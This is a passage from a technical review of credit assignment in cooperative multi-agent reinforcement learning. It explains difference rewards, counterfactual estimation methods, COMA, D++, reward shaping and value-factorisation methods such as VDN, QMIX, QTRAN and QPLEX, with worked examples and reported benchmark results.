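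G combined penalties for delays and for sectors with more aircraft than their official capacity. Agents with personalised rewards, which included the difference reward and estimates of it that needed less computation, reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that all received G. They reduced it by up to 67% compared with Monte Carlo estimation, an industry method that simulates many possible changes and selects the best.

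The advantage also appears outside reinforcement learning, with an evolutionary method that keeps and varies the best-scoring policies. Agogino and Tumer (2007), in *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic*, tested this method on a simulation of 300 aircraft with two points of congestion. Scoring each agent by its difference from the default improved the results by 30% over scoring every agent by G.

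Exploration rovers raise a further problem because each one sees only part of the area and may not move exactly as intended. Rovers must also make many decisions alone. For example, Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, describe an operator on Earth who sees a hazard on Mars and tells the rover to turn, but is already six minutes too late.

A reward that is ideal in theory may require information a rover doesn't have, so the designer has to compare imperfect alternatives. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, mapped how aligned and how learnable each candidate reward was, instead of training a whole team with it. In a changing environment, this let them select good rewards about a hundred times faster than with a full simulation. It also helped them design new rewards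 based on what the rovers could observe.

Kagan Tumer co-wrote all of these studies, from the bar problem to the rovers, and most of them used very simple learners. 't Hoen and Bohte's repeat of the token experiment also showed that learning settings can explain part of the performance gap between two rewards. But the main results agree with the mathematical prediction that the team reward will fall behind as more agents act independently.

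### When other agents react

The proof that difference rewards are aligned assumes that h doesn't change when the agent changes its action. This assumption fails if other agents copy the agent or otherwise respond to it, and the designer leaves their responses in h.

Wolpert and Tumer built a version of the bar problem to show this, in which each leader had two followers who always attended on the same night as the leader. Suppose a group earns 1 if all three attend on night 1 and 0 if all three attend on night 0. The formula for G also assigns a value, say 2, to the case where the leader attends on night 0 and both followers attend on night 1, although this never happens.

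If the default moves only the leader to night 0, the leader receives 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0, so it learns to choose night 0, which is the wrong choice. If the default also moves the followers, the leader receives 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing night 1, and the reward is aligned again.

The designer therefore has to reset everything the agent's action affected, including later events. In routing, for instance, data sent now may slow traffic that arrives afterwards, and a default that corrects only the current delays will not remove this effect.

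Wolpert and Tumer also tested whether the system could discover such effects by itself. It began with random guesses about which agents followed which, and in the worst case G started low and fell further. After 500 weeks, the system used past attendance to group each agent with the two others whose choices matched its own most closely. G then rose quickly to its maximum. This worked because followers copied their leaders exactly, which made the correlations easy to find.

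### Knowing what did not happen

Calculating a difference reward requires the value of G for an event that never took place. This is easy if the designer knows the formula for G and can tell what the agent affected. For the bar, the designer can count the people who came that night and calculate what the night would have been worth with one fewer, without running it again. In the routing experiment, each packet carried a running total of the differences at the routers it passed, and its destination sent the total back to those routers. Wolpert and colleagues consider it a major strength of the wonderful life utility that the calculation uses only G and a record of what happened, with no need for a model of how the system would have developed.

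A simulator can supply the missing value even if the formula is too complicated to work out by hand, but the extra runs take time. FACET took 15 minutes to simulate a day with 60,000 flights on a computer of the period. With 100 agents, a single round of learning would take more than 25 hours, because it requires one normal run and another run without each agent. Tumer and Agogino therefore also tested estimates that avoided most of these runs.

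Outside a simulator, the missing value may be impossible to obtain. A city cannot repeat Tuesday's traffic with one light set differently, and if G is a score from a customer or a human judge, there may be no formula for calculating the score of an outcome that never happened. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues identify two common obstacles, which are that the designer may not know the function behind G or may not have information about every agent's state and actions. They propose that each agent use a local estimate of G.

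## How can a contribution be estimated when events cannot be re-run?

A difference reward depends on what G would have been if one agent had acted differently, which nobody observes. Simulating that value takes an extra run for each agent in every round of learning. Many systems cannot be returned to an earlier state, although a program can restore a text transcript from a team of language models. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that researchers cannot exactly replay a StarCraft battle or events in the real world.

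Some methods for estimating an agent's contribution require the designer to know how the system works, while others need only the rewards that the agent has already received.

### Correcting the observed outcome

If the designer knows how each action spreads through the system, arithmetic can replace the simulation. Suppose several pumps feed two ponds, and the designer knows that pump 1 raises the first pond by 3 units and the second by 1. At the end of the day the levels are 8 and 5. Without pump 1 they would have been 5 and 4, whatever the other pumps did. If G is the product of the two levels, G is 40 and would have been 20 without pump 1, so pump 1's difference reward is 20.

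Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, give the general formula. If z is the list of final quantities and c_i is the list of changes that one unit of agent i's action causes, the agent's reward is

D_i = G(z) − G(z − a_i·c_i)

The agents' effects on z have to add up, but G itself can be any function of z.

Wolpert and Lawson tested this with 50 agents that each chose between two actions. Even when agents could see only 75% or 25% of the final quantities, they did clearly better than agents that received the full team reward.

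With limited visibility, the designer can calculate the reward in two ways. The first is to take the full G and subtract a value calculated from the visible quantities with the agent removed. This reward is aligned, but the other agents' effects on the hidden quantities appear only in the first term, so they remain as noise. The second is to calculate both terms from the visible quantities. That removes the noise but ignores the agent's own effect on the hidden quantities, so the wrong action sometimes earns a higher reward. Wolpert and Lawson found that this second reward was only about 90% aligned with G, yet the agents consistently did better with it.

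A slightly misaligned reward can lead more agents to the right action than an aligned but noisier one. Suppose each agent compares two actions whose effects differ by 1. One reward is aligned but has noise with a standard deviation of 10. The other has noise with a standard deviation of 1 but favours the wrong action for one agent in ten. The table shows the share of agents that pick the right action under each reward.

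| Trials of each action | Aligned, noisy reward | Slightly misaligned, clear reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 89% |
| 100 | 76% | 90% |
| 330 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

The clear reward is better until the agents have tried each action about 330 times. After that, more trials help only the agents with the aligned reward. Wolpert and Lawson likewise attribute the advantage in their experiment to faster progress early in training.

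The advantage was less reliable in a harder test, where the agents' effects did not simply add up and most changes lowered G. Wolpert and Lawson estimated each agent's effect from the slope of the system's response, treating the response as a straight line over short distances. One of the two slightly misaligned rewards was still among the best, but the other did worst of all. Results got worse over time under the team reward and three of the four limited-visibility rewards.

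### Learning a model of the reward

A designer who does not know how the system works can fit a model to past results and use it to estimate the missing value. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) describes two early versions of this approach. Proper and Tumer fitted simple linear functions. Colby and colleagues gave each agent its own model, which estimates G from the situation and that agent's action alone.

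A model that leaves out the other agents' actions may not remove the noise those actions cause. Suppose a survey robot cannot see where its partner went. If the partner chooses at random, G without the robot is 10 half the time and 4 the other half, so the robot's model predicts the average, 7, every day. Subtracting this constant from G leaves a reward that varies as much as G does.

Castellini and colleagues trained one central neural network, after each step, to predict the shared reward from the situation and the actions of all the agents. To estimate agent i's contribution, the method keeps the other agents' actions fixed and uses the network to predict the reward for each action that agent i could have taken. It averages these predictions, weighted by the agent's action probabilities, and subtracts the average from the actual reward. The result is an estimate of the aristocrat utility.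 An agent with five possible actions needs five predictions, however many teammates it has.

The network's errors affect only the subtracted term, which the agent's action cannot change within a single step. An error therefore shifts the rewards for all the agent's actions by the same amount, which adds noise but does not favour a wrong action on average.

This protection fails when an action has delayed effects. Suppose Robot 1 opens a gate on day 1, and Robot 2 collects data worth 10 behind it on day 2. Nothing Robot 1 does on day 2 affects those data, so the 10 appears in both terms of Robot 1's reward for that day and cancels. Robot 1 gets no credit for opening the gate. Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that their subtraction never changes the average update, but the proof assumes that the subtracted terms for later steps are independent of the agent's current action, which is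 false in the gate example.

Castellini and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. In the other, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. With exact difference rewards, the rovers always learned good policies. The learned model did as well with three rovers but fell behind in larger teams, where its predictions for rarely seen situations were less accurate. In the predator task, it performed as well as the exact rewards or nearly as well.

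Another test added artificial noise to the values in the subtracted term. Errors that were equally likely to be too high or too low mostly cancelled out when averaged over an agent's actions. Deleting some of the values did more damage, especially in the rover task, where the team received a reward at almost every step.

A model can also divide a reward over time. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that splits an infrequent team reward across both the agents and the steps that led to it. In simulated football and a simplified version of the StarCraft battles, agents trained with this method learned faster and reached better results than agents trained with two earlier methods of this kind.

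### Treating everyone else as drifting noise

An agent may know nothing except where it was and what the global reward was each time. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, showed that even this can be enough if the other agents' combined contribution changes gradually. Their method models the global reward at time t as

g_t = r(s_t) + b_t

where r(s_t) is the fixed value of the agent's own situation and b_t is everyone else's contribution, which drifts by a small random amount at each step.

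Suppose an agent receives 50 at location P, then 60 at location Q, then 54 when it returns to P. Because the value of P is fixed, the others' contribution must have risen by 4. If half of that rise came before the visit to Q, the agent would have received 52 at P instead of 60 at Q, so Q is worth about 8 more than P. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities through noisy measurements, makes this kind of inference after every step. The agent then learns from its estimate of r instead of the global reward.

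In a test with one agent and artificial noise, the agent's true rewards lay between 0 and 20, but the signal it received ranged from about −10 to 250. The filter's estimates were all about 4 too low, but this did no harm because the filter still recovered the differences between the rewards.

Chang and colleagues then put ten agents in a grid world and gave each one the sum of all their rewards. Seven of the agents with filters found the best policy, and the other three came close. About half of the ordinary Q-learners found the best policy first. When the others caught up, the global reward rose whatever the first group did, and the first group unlearned its good behaviour. Filtering also helped in a simulated radio network where eight mobile relays had to position themselves to carry messages.

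The ten agents in the grid world could not interfere with one another, so G was a sum of separate contributions. The filter cannot represent an action whose value depends on a partner. If the partner chooses at random, a survey robot would estimate that A is worth 3 more than B, because its average G is 12 at A and 9 at B. Both robots would then tend to go to A. The filter treats each site's value as fixed, so its estimates would also be slow to adjust after B became the better choice.

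### Estimating contributions with a central critic

Foerster and colleagues' method, called COMA, uses central information during training to account for both partners and delayed effects. It trains a critic, Q(s, a), to predict the total future reward when the team takes joint action a in situation s. Each agent's policy then learns from an advantage calculated from the critic:

A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b p_i(b) · Q(s, (b, a_-i))

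The first term is the critic's estimate for the actions the team took. The second is its average estimate over the actions agent i might have taken, with the other agents' actions unchanged. The formula is the aristocrat utility with Q in place of G. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a learned critic therefore replaces a model of the environment. Because Q includes future rewards, Robot 1 would get credit for opening the gate once the critic had learned what usually follows.

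COMA also avoids the aristocrat utility's problem with outdated reward estimates, because its agents do not store any. They use each advantage once to adjust the policy, and the subtracted term does not change the average adjustment.

The critic also has to be small enough to train. With five agents that each have ten actions, a network with a separate output for every joint action would need 100,000 outputs. COMA instead gives the critic the other agents' actions as input, so it needs only ten outputs, one for each action of the agent it is evaluating.

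Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles where each agent could see only as far as its unit could shoot. The table gives average win rates over 35 training runs. The comparison with the ordinary baseline is the most informative because that method also used a central critic but subtracted the same value for every agent.

| Battle | Better of two independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Simple scripted rule |
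|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

Giving each agent separate credit added between 4 and 10 percentage points. In the last battle, however, a rule under which the units ran forward and attacked one enemy at a time still did better than every learning method.

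COMA did less well in later comparisons. The method introduced in *CM3* (2018) learned several navigation and teamwork tasks significantly faster than COMA. In Castellini and colleagues' predator task, COMA did worse than simple independent learners when there were five or eight predators. This may be partly because they chose the learning rates using three agents and kept them for the larger teams. They attribute the result to the critic, which quickly learned to predict the values of a poor joint policy accurately and so kept the agents on that policy. In the rover task, the critic's prediction errors were larger and grew with team size.

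Such errors are more harmful in COMA than in a learned reward model because they affect both terms of the advantage. Suppose the two survey robots have tried every combination except (B, B). Moving one robot from A to B raised G from 10 to 14, so a model that adds the robots' effects predicts a G of 18 if both go to B. The true value is 4. The table shows Robot 1's credit when Robot 2 is at B and Robot 1 chooses each site half the time.

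| Robot 1's choice | Correct values | Reward model with the error | Critic with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| B | −5 | −12 | +2 |

A still earns 10 more than B with the reward model, because the first term is the actual G. With the critic, the error reverses the order and pushes Robot 1 towards B.

The robots would soon try (B, B), and the critic would correct this mistake from the result. If the critic instead undervalues a good joint action, the error can last much longer, because the agents avoid that action and the critic gets little new evidence about it. Castellini and colleagues note that COMA needs accurate values even for actions that the agents rarely take. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions for later steps, so an error in one estimate can spread to others.

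The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the subtracted term is hard to estimate when the value changes sharply with the other agents' actions. Their method predicts which features of the environment an agent will encounter and separately learns the value of each feature. It then uses a learned filter to pick out the features that mostly reflect other agents' contributions, and subtracts the value of those features. This avoids learning a value for every joint action, but it depends on the filter separating the features correctly.

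### When one agent makes no difference

Even a perfect counterfactual can be useless if a task needs several agents at once. Suppose two robots must work together to lift a load worth 10. A robot that arrives alone adds nothing to G, so its difference reward is 0, the same as if it had stayed away. If each robot happens to be at the load 5% of the time, they receive a useful reward only once in 400 rounds, or once in 8,000 if the load needs three robots.

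Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, addressed this by asking what would happen if the agent had help. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, give the formula as

D++_i(n) = [G(with n added copies of agent i) − G] / n

An agent receives its ordinary difference reward unless adding all the imagined partners the task could require would give a higher reward. In that case, the method adds them one at a time until the reward rises. The table shows the result for a load that needs three robots.

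| Robots at the load | G | Each robot's difference reward | Each robot's reward with D++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first robot now has a reason to go to the load and wait. But this reward is no longer aligned with G. If a load needs only two robots, a robot waiting there alone already receives 10, so it would leave a site where it was earning 4 to wait at the load, even if no partner ever came. Two robots waiting at different loads would also gain nothing by joining each other, although doing so would raise G from 0 to 10.

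Imagining copies of itself does not help an agent if the task needs different kinds of robots. A robot with a camera learns nothing from imagining a second robot with a camera when the site also needs a drill. Dixit and colleagues therefore had agents learn which types of imagined partner tended to produce a reward. In simulations with ten rovers and sites that each needed three, this method did over 40% better than choosing the imagined partners at random. Rovers that imagined only copies of themselves failed to coordinate.

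D++ still requires a way to calculate G for the imagined team. A model trained on past results may not be able to estimate it, because if the team has never lifted the load, all of those results are zero. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer instead change the task during training, including the number of agents that each part requires, so that the agents can practise before they face the full problem.

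### Adding hints without changing the goal

Designers can also reward an agent for getting closer to a useful position, but a poorly designed bonus may teach the wrong behaviour. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for staying balanced on the way to a destination and learned to ride in circles.

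Potential-based shaping prevents this by giving every situation s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, its reward becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1, a robot that reaches a load with a potential of 3 gains 3 on arrival and loses 3 when it leaves or the episode ends. Going in circles earns nothing extra. If the final potential is always zero, the bonuses over a whole episode add up to a number that depends only on where the agent started, so the Nash equilibria stay the same.

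The hint can still affect which equilibrium the agents find. When the potentials are fixed, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with higher value estimates for the situations the designer prefers. The agent tries those situations earlier, but keeps returning to them only if the real rewards justify it. A suitable hint could lead the agents in the climbing game to (X, X), though the designer would have to know that X was worth trying.

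Devlin and colleagues combined such hints with difference rewards in a problem where 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach. The agents learned up to 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone. In other tests, the combination improved the final result by up to 196%. However, the hints contained a lot of information. On the beach, they directed each agent to a particular section, in an arrangement close to the best one.

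Another hint was generated automatically, using the value of G without the agent as the potential. In the beach problem, it improved on G alone but did worse than G with the handmade hints. It also requires that counterfactual value, which a designer may not have.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) tested whether agents could learn their own reward bonuses from what they saw locally. These agents scored −24.2, about the same as independent learners at −23.2, while MAPPO, which has a central critic, scored 1.9. The evidence is weak because the study used one task with three agents and only three training runs per method. MAPPO also covered fewer landmarks than the other methods, although the task was to cover them.

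### Why ordinary neural networks avoid the problem

A neural network may contain millions of units that jointly produce one result, yet standard training gives each unit its own accurate signal. This is possible because the designer knows every connection in the network and the exact formula for the error. Backpropagation starts with the effect of each output on the error and works backwards through the connections to calculate each unit's signal.

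For example, suppose that a small increase in a unit's activity raises one output by twice that increase and lowers another by the increase itself. If the objective rises by 3 for each increase of 1 in the first output and by 4 for each increase of 1 in the second, the marginal effect of the unit's activity is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A single backward pass calculates this effect for every unit in the network. By contrast, each element in Barto and Anderson's early networks had only the shared score to learn from.

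Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, connect gradient learning to difference rewards. An agent's action changes the global objective G and the agent's difference reward by the same amount, so a unit that follows the gradient of G also improves its difference reward, without anyone calculating the difference.

Teams of robots usually cannot use this method because their environment returns a score without a gradient. Balduzzi and Ghifary worked around this by adding small random changes to a controller's actions and training a separate network to estimate the gradient from the results. Their method learned to control a simulated octopus arm better than earlier methods. It requires actions that vary smoothly, such as the force on a joint, so it would not apply directly to a choice between two sites.

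An exact marginal effect doesn't solve the load-lifting problem either. Suppose x and y are the two robots' efforts and G = 10xy. If both efforts are zero, changing only one leaves G at zero, so backpropagation gives both robots a signal of zero.

### What each method requires

The table compares the methods. The last column gives the extra work for one agent after one step or round of learning.

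| Method | What it needs | Main source of error | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running events | A simulator that can return to an earlier moment | An inaccurate simulator | One simulation |
| Correcting the outcome | Knowledge of how the agent's action spreads | Hidden quantities, or effects that do not add up | One calculation of G |
| Learned reward model | Everyone's actions and many past rewards | Noise from poor predictions, and missed delayed effects | One prediction per possible action |
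| Filtering | The agent's own situations and the global reward | Actions whose value depends on other agents | One filter update, which is slower with more situations |
| COMA | Everyone's actions and a central critic during training | Critic errors, which can reverse the credit | One pass through the critic |
| D++ | A way to calculate G with imagined partners | Rewards for waiting where no help arrives | Up to one calculation of G per imagined partner, plus the difference reward |
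| Potential-based shaping | A judgement about which situations are useful | Poor hints, which slow learning but leave the equilibria unchanged | Two potential values |
| Backpropagation | A differentiable objective and known connections | None for small changes, but no information about large ones | A share of one backward pass |

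## Can a team learn to divide the credit by itself?

COMA and the learned reward models estimate an agent's contribution by comparing its action with the alternatives. Value factorisation instead gives each agent its own value function and trains the functions together so that their combination predicts the team's result. The designer supplies only the team reward, and training determines each agent's share.

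### How value factorisation works

Each agent has a value function that scores its possible actions using only what that agent can observe. A mixing function combines the scores of the actions the agents took into one estimate, Q_tot, of the value of the joint action. Sunehag and colleagues used the simplest mixing function, a sum, in their value-decomposition networks (VDN).

Suppose two agents value their chosen actions at 3 and 4, so the team's estimate is their sum, 7, and the team then receives 10. Backpropagation passes the error of 3 through the sum to both agents. If each raises its value by a tenth of the error, the new estimate is 7.6. The agents can't tell from one trial which of them deserved the increase, but this becomes clear over many trials, as each action is paired with different actions by the other agent.

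In a task with several steps, the training target also includes the value of the best joint action at the next step. If each agent picks the action it values most, ten agents with ten actions each compare only 100 values in total, instead of ten billion joint actions. After training, the designer can discard the mixing function and let each agent act alone on its own values.

This is safe only if the agents' separate choices agree with the combined estimate. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement the individual-global-max condition:

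argmax Q_tot(a) = (argmax Q_1(a_1), …, argmax Q_n(a_n))

Here argmax means the action with the highest value, so the agents' individual best actions must together form the best joint action. A sum always meets this condition, because the total is highest when every term is. But the condition applies to the estimate, Q_tot, and not to the real rewards, so the agents can still agree on a bad joint action if Q_tot is wrong.

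### From a sum to a monotone mixture

Sunehag and colleagues developed VDN partly to address the problem of lazy agents. They tested it on seven two-player maze tasks, and it did much better than independent learners or a single central learner. But in the hardest version of an object-fetching task, one agent still became lazy unless the two shared network weights.

A sum is exact only if the value of one agent's action never depends on what the others do. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which relaxes this requirement by using a small neural network as the mixing function. The function can take any shape, provided that Q_tot never falls when an agent's value rises, so the individual-global-max condition still holds. To guarantee this, the network uses no negative weights. A second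 network sets those weights from the full state of the environment, which is available only during training.

Rashid and colleagues used a two-step game to show what the extra flexibility adds. Agent 1 first chooses between two rooms. In the first room, the team always earns 7. In the second, it earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best-fitting sum of the agents' values puts the reward for two Bs at only 6.5, because a sum gives each agent's B the same value whatever the other agent does, and here the second B adds much more than the first. Agents trained with VDN therefore chose the first room and earned 7. QMIX estimated the second room's rewards correctly, so its agents chose that room and earned 8.

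QMIX can represent a joint value if and only if each agent ranks its actions in the same order whatever the others do. The two survey robots' task fails this condition because each robot's better action depends on what the other chooses at the same time.

### When the best fit points to the wrong action

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out which values a sum learns if the agents explore independently. For a one-step task with n agents, the result is

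Q_i(a_i) = M_i(a_i) − ((n−1)/n)·M + w_i

where M_i(a_i) is the team's average result when agent i takes action a_i, and M is its average result overall. The constants w_i can be anything that adds up to zero across the agents.

For the two survey robots, the averages under random play were 12 for A, 9 for B and 10.5 overall. With w_i = 0, each robot's value is therefore 6.75 for A and 3.75 for B. The table compares G with the best-fitting sum and the best-fitting monotone mixture.

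| Robots' choices | G | Best sum | Best monotone mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| One at each site | 14 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| Both at B | 4 | 7.5 | 4 |

Both methods send the two robots to A. The monotone mixture gives the first two rows the same value, but it can give (B, B) a lower value only if each robot's value for A is higher than its value for B.

Son and colleagues devised the standard counterexample. Two agents each choose A, B or C and share the reward in the table.

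| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

When the partner chooses at random, action A earns −5.3 on average, while B and C each earn −4. The best-fitting sum assigns −6.2 to (A, A), −4.9 to any combination with one A and −3.6 to any combination without A. The agents therefore avoid A and earn 0 instead of 8. This is relative overgeneralisation again, because a sum compares actions by their average over the partner's choices, as the independent learners in the climbing game did.

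Son and colleagues trained both methods on 20,000 steps of random play. The VDN agents chose a joint action worth 0, as the calculation predicts. The QMIX agents did too, after learning values of about −8 for every combination that included A and about 0 for the rest.

QMIX's failure in this game needs a different explanation from VDN's, because a monotone mixture can fit the game better than the trained one did. The learned values have a total squared error of about 320. A mixture that gave (A, A) a value of 8 and every other joint action −6 would have an error of 288, and both agents would choose A. Training probably missed this mixture because A's poor average pushes its value down early on, and moving A from last place to first means passing through fits that are worse than both the learned one and the better one. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the failure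 in this game as a property of the best monotone fit, but the fit it shows has an error of 400, which is higher than 288.

In *QPLEX*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) made the game harder by raising the rewards for (B, B) and (C, C) from 0 to 6, and in this version even the best monotone fit fails. The lowest possible error is now 486 when A is ranked first and 344 when A is ranked last, so a perfectly trained monotone mixture would earn at most 6.

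These calculations assume that every joint action appears equally often, but in practice the agents' behaviour determines how often each one appears. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each joint action in the training error by how often the current policy takes it. In the standard counterexample, a sum ranks A first once each agent chooses A more than 37.5% of the time, which is only slightly more often than in random play. But agents that have learned to avoid A try it only when they explore, so new data keep reinforcing the mistake.

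The survey robots' mistake is less stable. Once a robot's partner goes to A more than 71% of the time, B gives that robot a higher average reward. Continued training therefore tends to separate them, although they still have to avoid both switching at once.

Another experiment by Son and colleagues shows the same dependence on the data. Ten agents had to keep their combined use of a resource close to a target. VDN and QMIX both found the best arrangement when exploration decreased over time, but did much worse when the agents kept choosing at random.

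### Fuller ways to combine the values

One remedy is to weight errors on good joint actions more heavily. In the standard counterexample, even a plain sum ranks (A, A) highest if every other joint action has less than three-quarters of its weight. Rashid and colleagues proved that a suitable weighting always makes a monotone mixture give the best joint action the highest value. Since the designer doesn't know which action that is, the method trains a second, unrestricted network to estimate joint values, then gives full weight to the joint actions that the mixture undervalues. The proof covers an idealised version in which the learner can check every joint action.

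QTRAN trains an unrestricted network for the joint value alongside a sum that guides the agents. The sum must equal the joint value for the actions the agents currently prefer, and must be at least as high as the joint value everywhere else. If the agents preferred (B, B), the sum there would be 0, but the sum for (A, A) would have to be at least 8, so the agents would switch to (A, A). In Son and colleagues' experiment, the sum reached 8.0 for (A, A). It also gave 6.1 to a combination whose true reward was −12, but this did no harm because 6.1 is below 8.

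Checking this rule for every joint action takes too long in a large team, so QTRAN uses penalties that enforce it only approximately. QTRAN still helped in a hunting game where two predators had to catch prey together and the team lost points if one tried alone. With four predators and more points lost for solo attempts, VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey, while the better of two QTRAN versions learned to hunt. But on StarCraft, QTRAN learned far more slowly than VDN and QMIX on one easy map and performed poorly on another.

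QPLEX builds the individual-global-max condition into the network. It starts from the value of the best joint action and subtracts a penalty for each agent that departs from its own best action. The size of each penalty can depend on all the agents' actions. In the standard counterexample, the best value is 8. If one agent leaves A, its penalty is 20, which gives −12. If both leave, each penalty is 4, which gives 0. A monotone mixture cannot represent these values, because its team value cannot rise when the second agent also moves to an action that ranks lower.

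| Method | How it combines the agents' values | What it can represent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | Adds them | Separate contributions | Misses every interaction between agents |
| QMIX | Uses a function that never falls when one of them rises | Interactions that never change an agent's ranking of its actions | Fails when the best action depends on a partner's current choice |
| QTRAN | Adds them, guided by an unrestricted joint value | Many tasks that defeat VDN and QMIX, including the counterexample | Enforces its rule only approximately |
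| QPLEX | Subtracts penalties that depend on the joint action | Every joint value that meets the individual-global-max condition | Needs a more complex network, which may scale less well |

QPLEX can represent the value of (A, A), but the team still has to try that combination often enough to learn it. VDN has another problem in tasks with several steps, where it builds each new estimate partly from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues' analysis of the sum showed that the errors can then grow without limit. Learning from the agents' current behaviour makes such growth less likely near a good solution.

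### What the learned shares mean

The learned values sometimes seem to reflect what each agent contributed. In Sunehag and colleagues' fetching task, the team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, and the reward did not identify the agent responsible. But one agent's value rose shortly before that agent made a delivery, while the other's mostly did not.

But many splits can fit the same data. Suppose the two robots survey separate valleys, so their results add up, and each robot's true contribution is 10 at its own site A or 4 at its own site B.

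| Robots' choices | G | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 20 | 10 + 10 | 16 + 4 |
| A, B | 14 | 10 + 4 | 16 − 2 |
| B, A | 14 | 4 + 10 | 10 + 4 |
| B, B | 8 | 4 + 4 | 10 − 2 |

Both splits predict every total exactly and send both robots to A, so they have the same training error. The second split makes Robot 1 look four times as valuable as Robot 2, although they contribute the same amount. The difference comes from the constants w_i in the formula for the sum.

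In both splits, each robot values A at 6 more than B, which is the correct difference. The robots can fail to learn even this difference if their choices are linked. If they always choose the same letter, the data contain only the totals 20 and 8. A split that gives Robot 1 the whole total and Robot 2 nothing then fits perfectly, and Robot 2 has no reason to prefer A. With a monotone mixture, the differences have no fixed size, because the network can double an agent's values and halve the weight it gives them.

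When the agents' actions interact, the shares can also be higher for the worse action. If both original robots are at A, each adds nothing to G and could add 4 by moving to B. The best sum still gives each robot a higher value for A, because it averages over days when the partner was elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe the sum as a form of counterfactual credit assignment, since it compares an action's average result with a baseline. But that comparison covers all the partner's choices, while a difference reward measures what the agent added to one particular outcome.

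Kim and colleagues note that VDN's shares are in theory perfectly learnable, because each depends only on its own agent, but that this holds only if the team's value really is a sum. Rashid and colleagues also say that each agent's function is not, strictly speaking, an estimate of expected reward. The shares are useful for choosing actions together, but a designer who wants to know which agent to repair, replace or pay should measure each agent's contribution directly.

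### The StarCraft results and their critics

The StarCraft benchmark on which independent learners did so well is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which has 14 battles for teams of 2 to 27 agents. Rashid and colleagues designed it and used it to compare these methods. QMIX had the highest win rate overall and won more than 95% of battles on all five easy maps, but it made real progress on only two of the five hardest. Independent learners did better on one map with large armies, where they easily found a winning strategy while the other methods struggled.

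QMIX is designed to learn richer mixing functions than weighted sums, but Rashid and colleagues found that most of the functions it learned were close to weighted sums. A two-layer version limited to weighted sums did nearly as well as the full method, while a one-layer version that could represent exactly the same functions did worse. The second layer therefore helped mainly by making training easier. Access to the full state also helped. Richer mixing functions thus explain little of QMIX's lead over VDN on these maps, although the two-step game shows that they can matter.

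Ellis, Cook and colleagues raised a broader objection in *SMACv2* (2022). They showed that agents could win a meaningful share of battles on many of the original maps with a policy that depended only on the time step. The battles varied so little that a memorised sequence of moves often worked. Their revised benchmark varies the units and starting positions in each battle, so agents have to respond to what they see.

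Rankings also changed with the implementation. In later tests by Yu and colleagues, QMIX won more than 80% of battles on three of the five hardest maps, although its basic method had not changed. Carefully tuned PPO agents, including independent learners, still matched or beat it on the four hard maps compared earlier. A gap between two published win rates may therefore reflect tuning as much as how each method divides credit.

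*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops the requirement that the mixing function be monotone and analyses how the values change during training. If the agents mostly take the actions they currently value most, only solutions that meet the individual-global-max condition are stable. Small disturbances move the values away from any other solution. In tests on small reward tables, StarCraft and simulated football, the unrestricted version consistently did better than monotone methods. This is good evidence for factorisation without QMIX's restriction, although the mathematical analysis covers only tasks with a single situation and agents that explore little.

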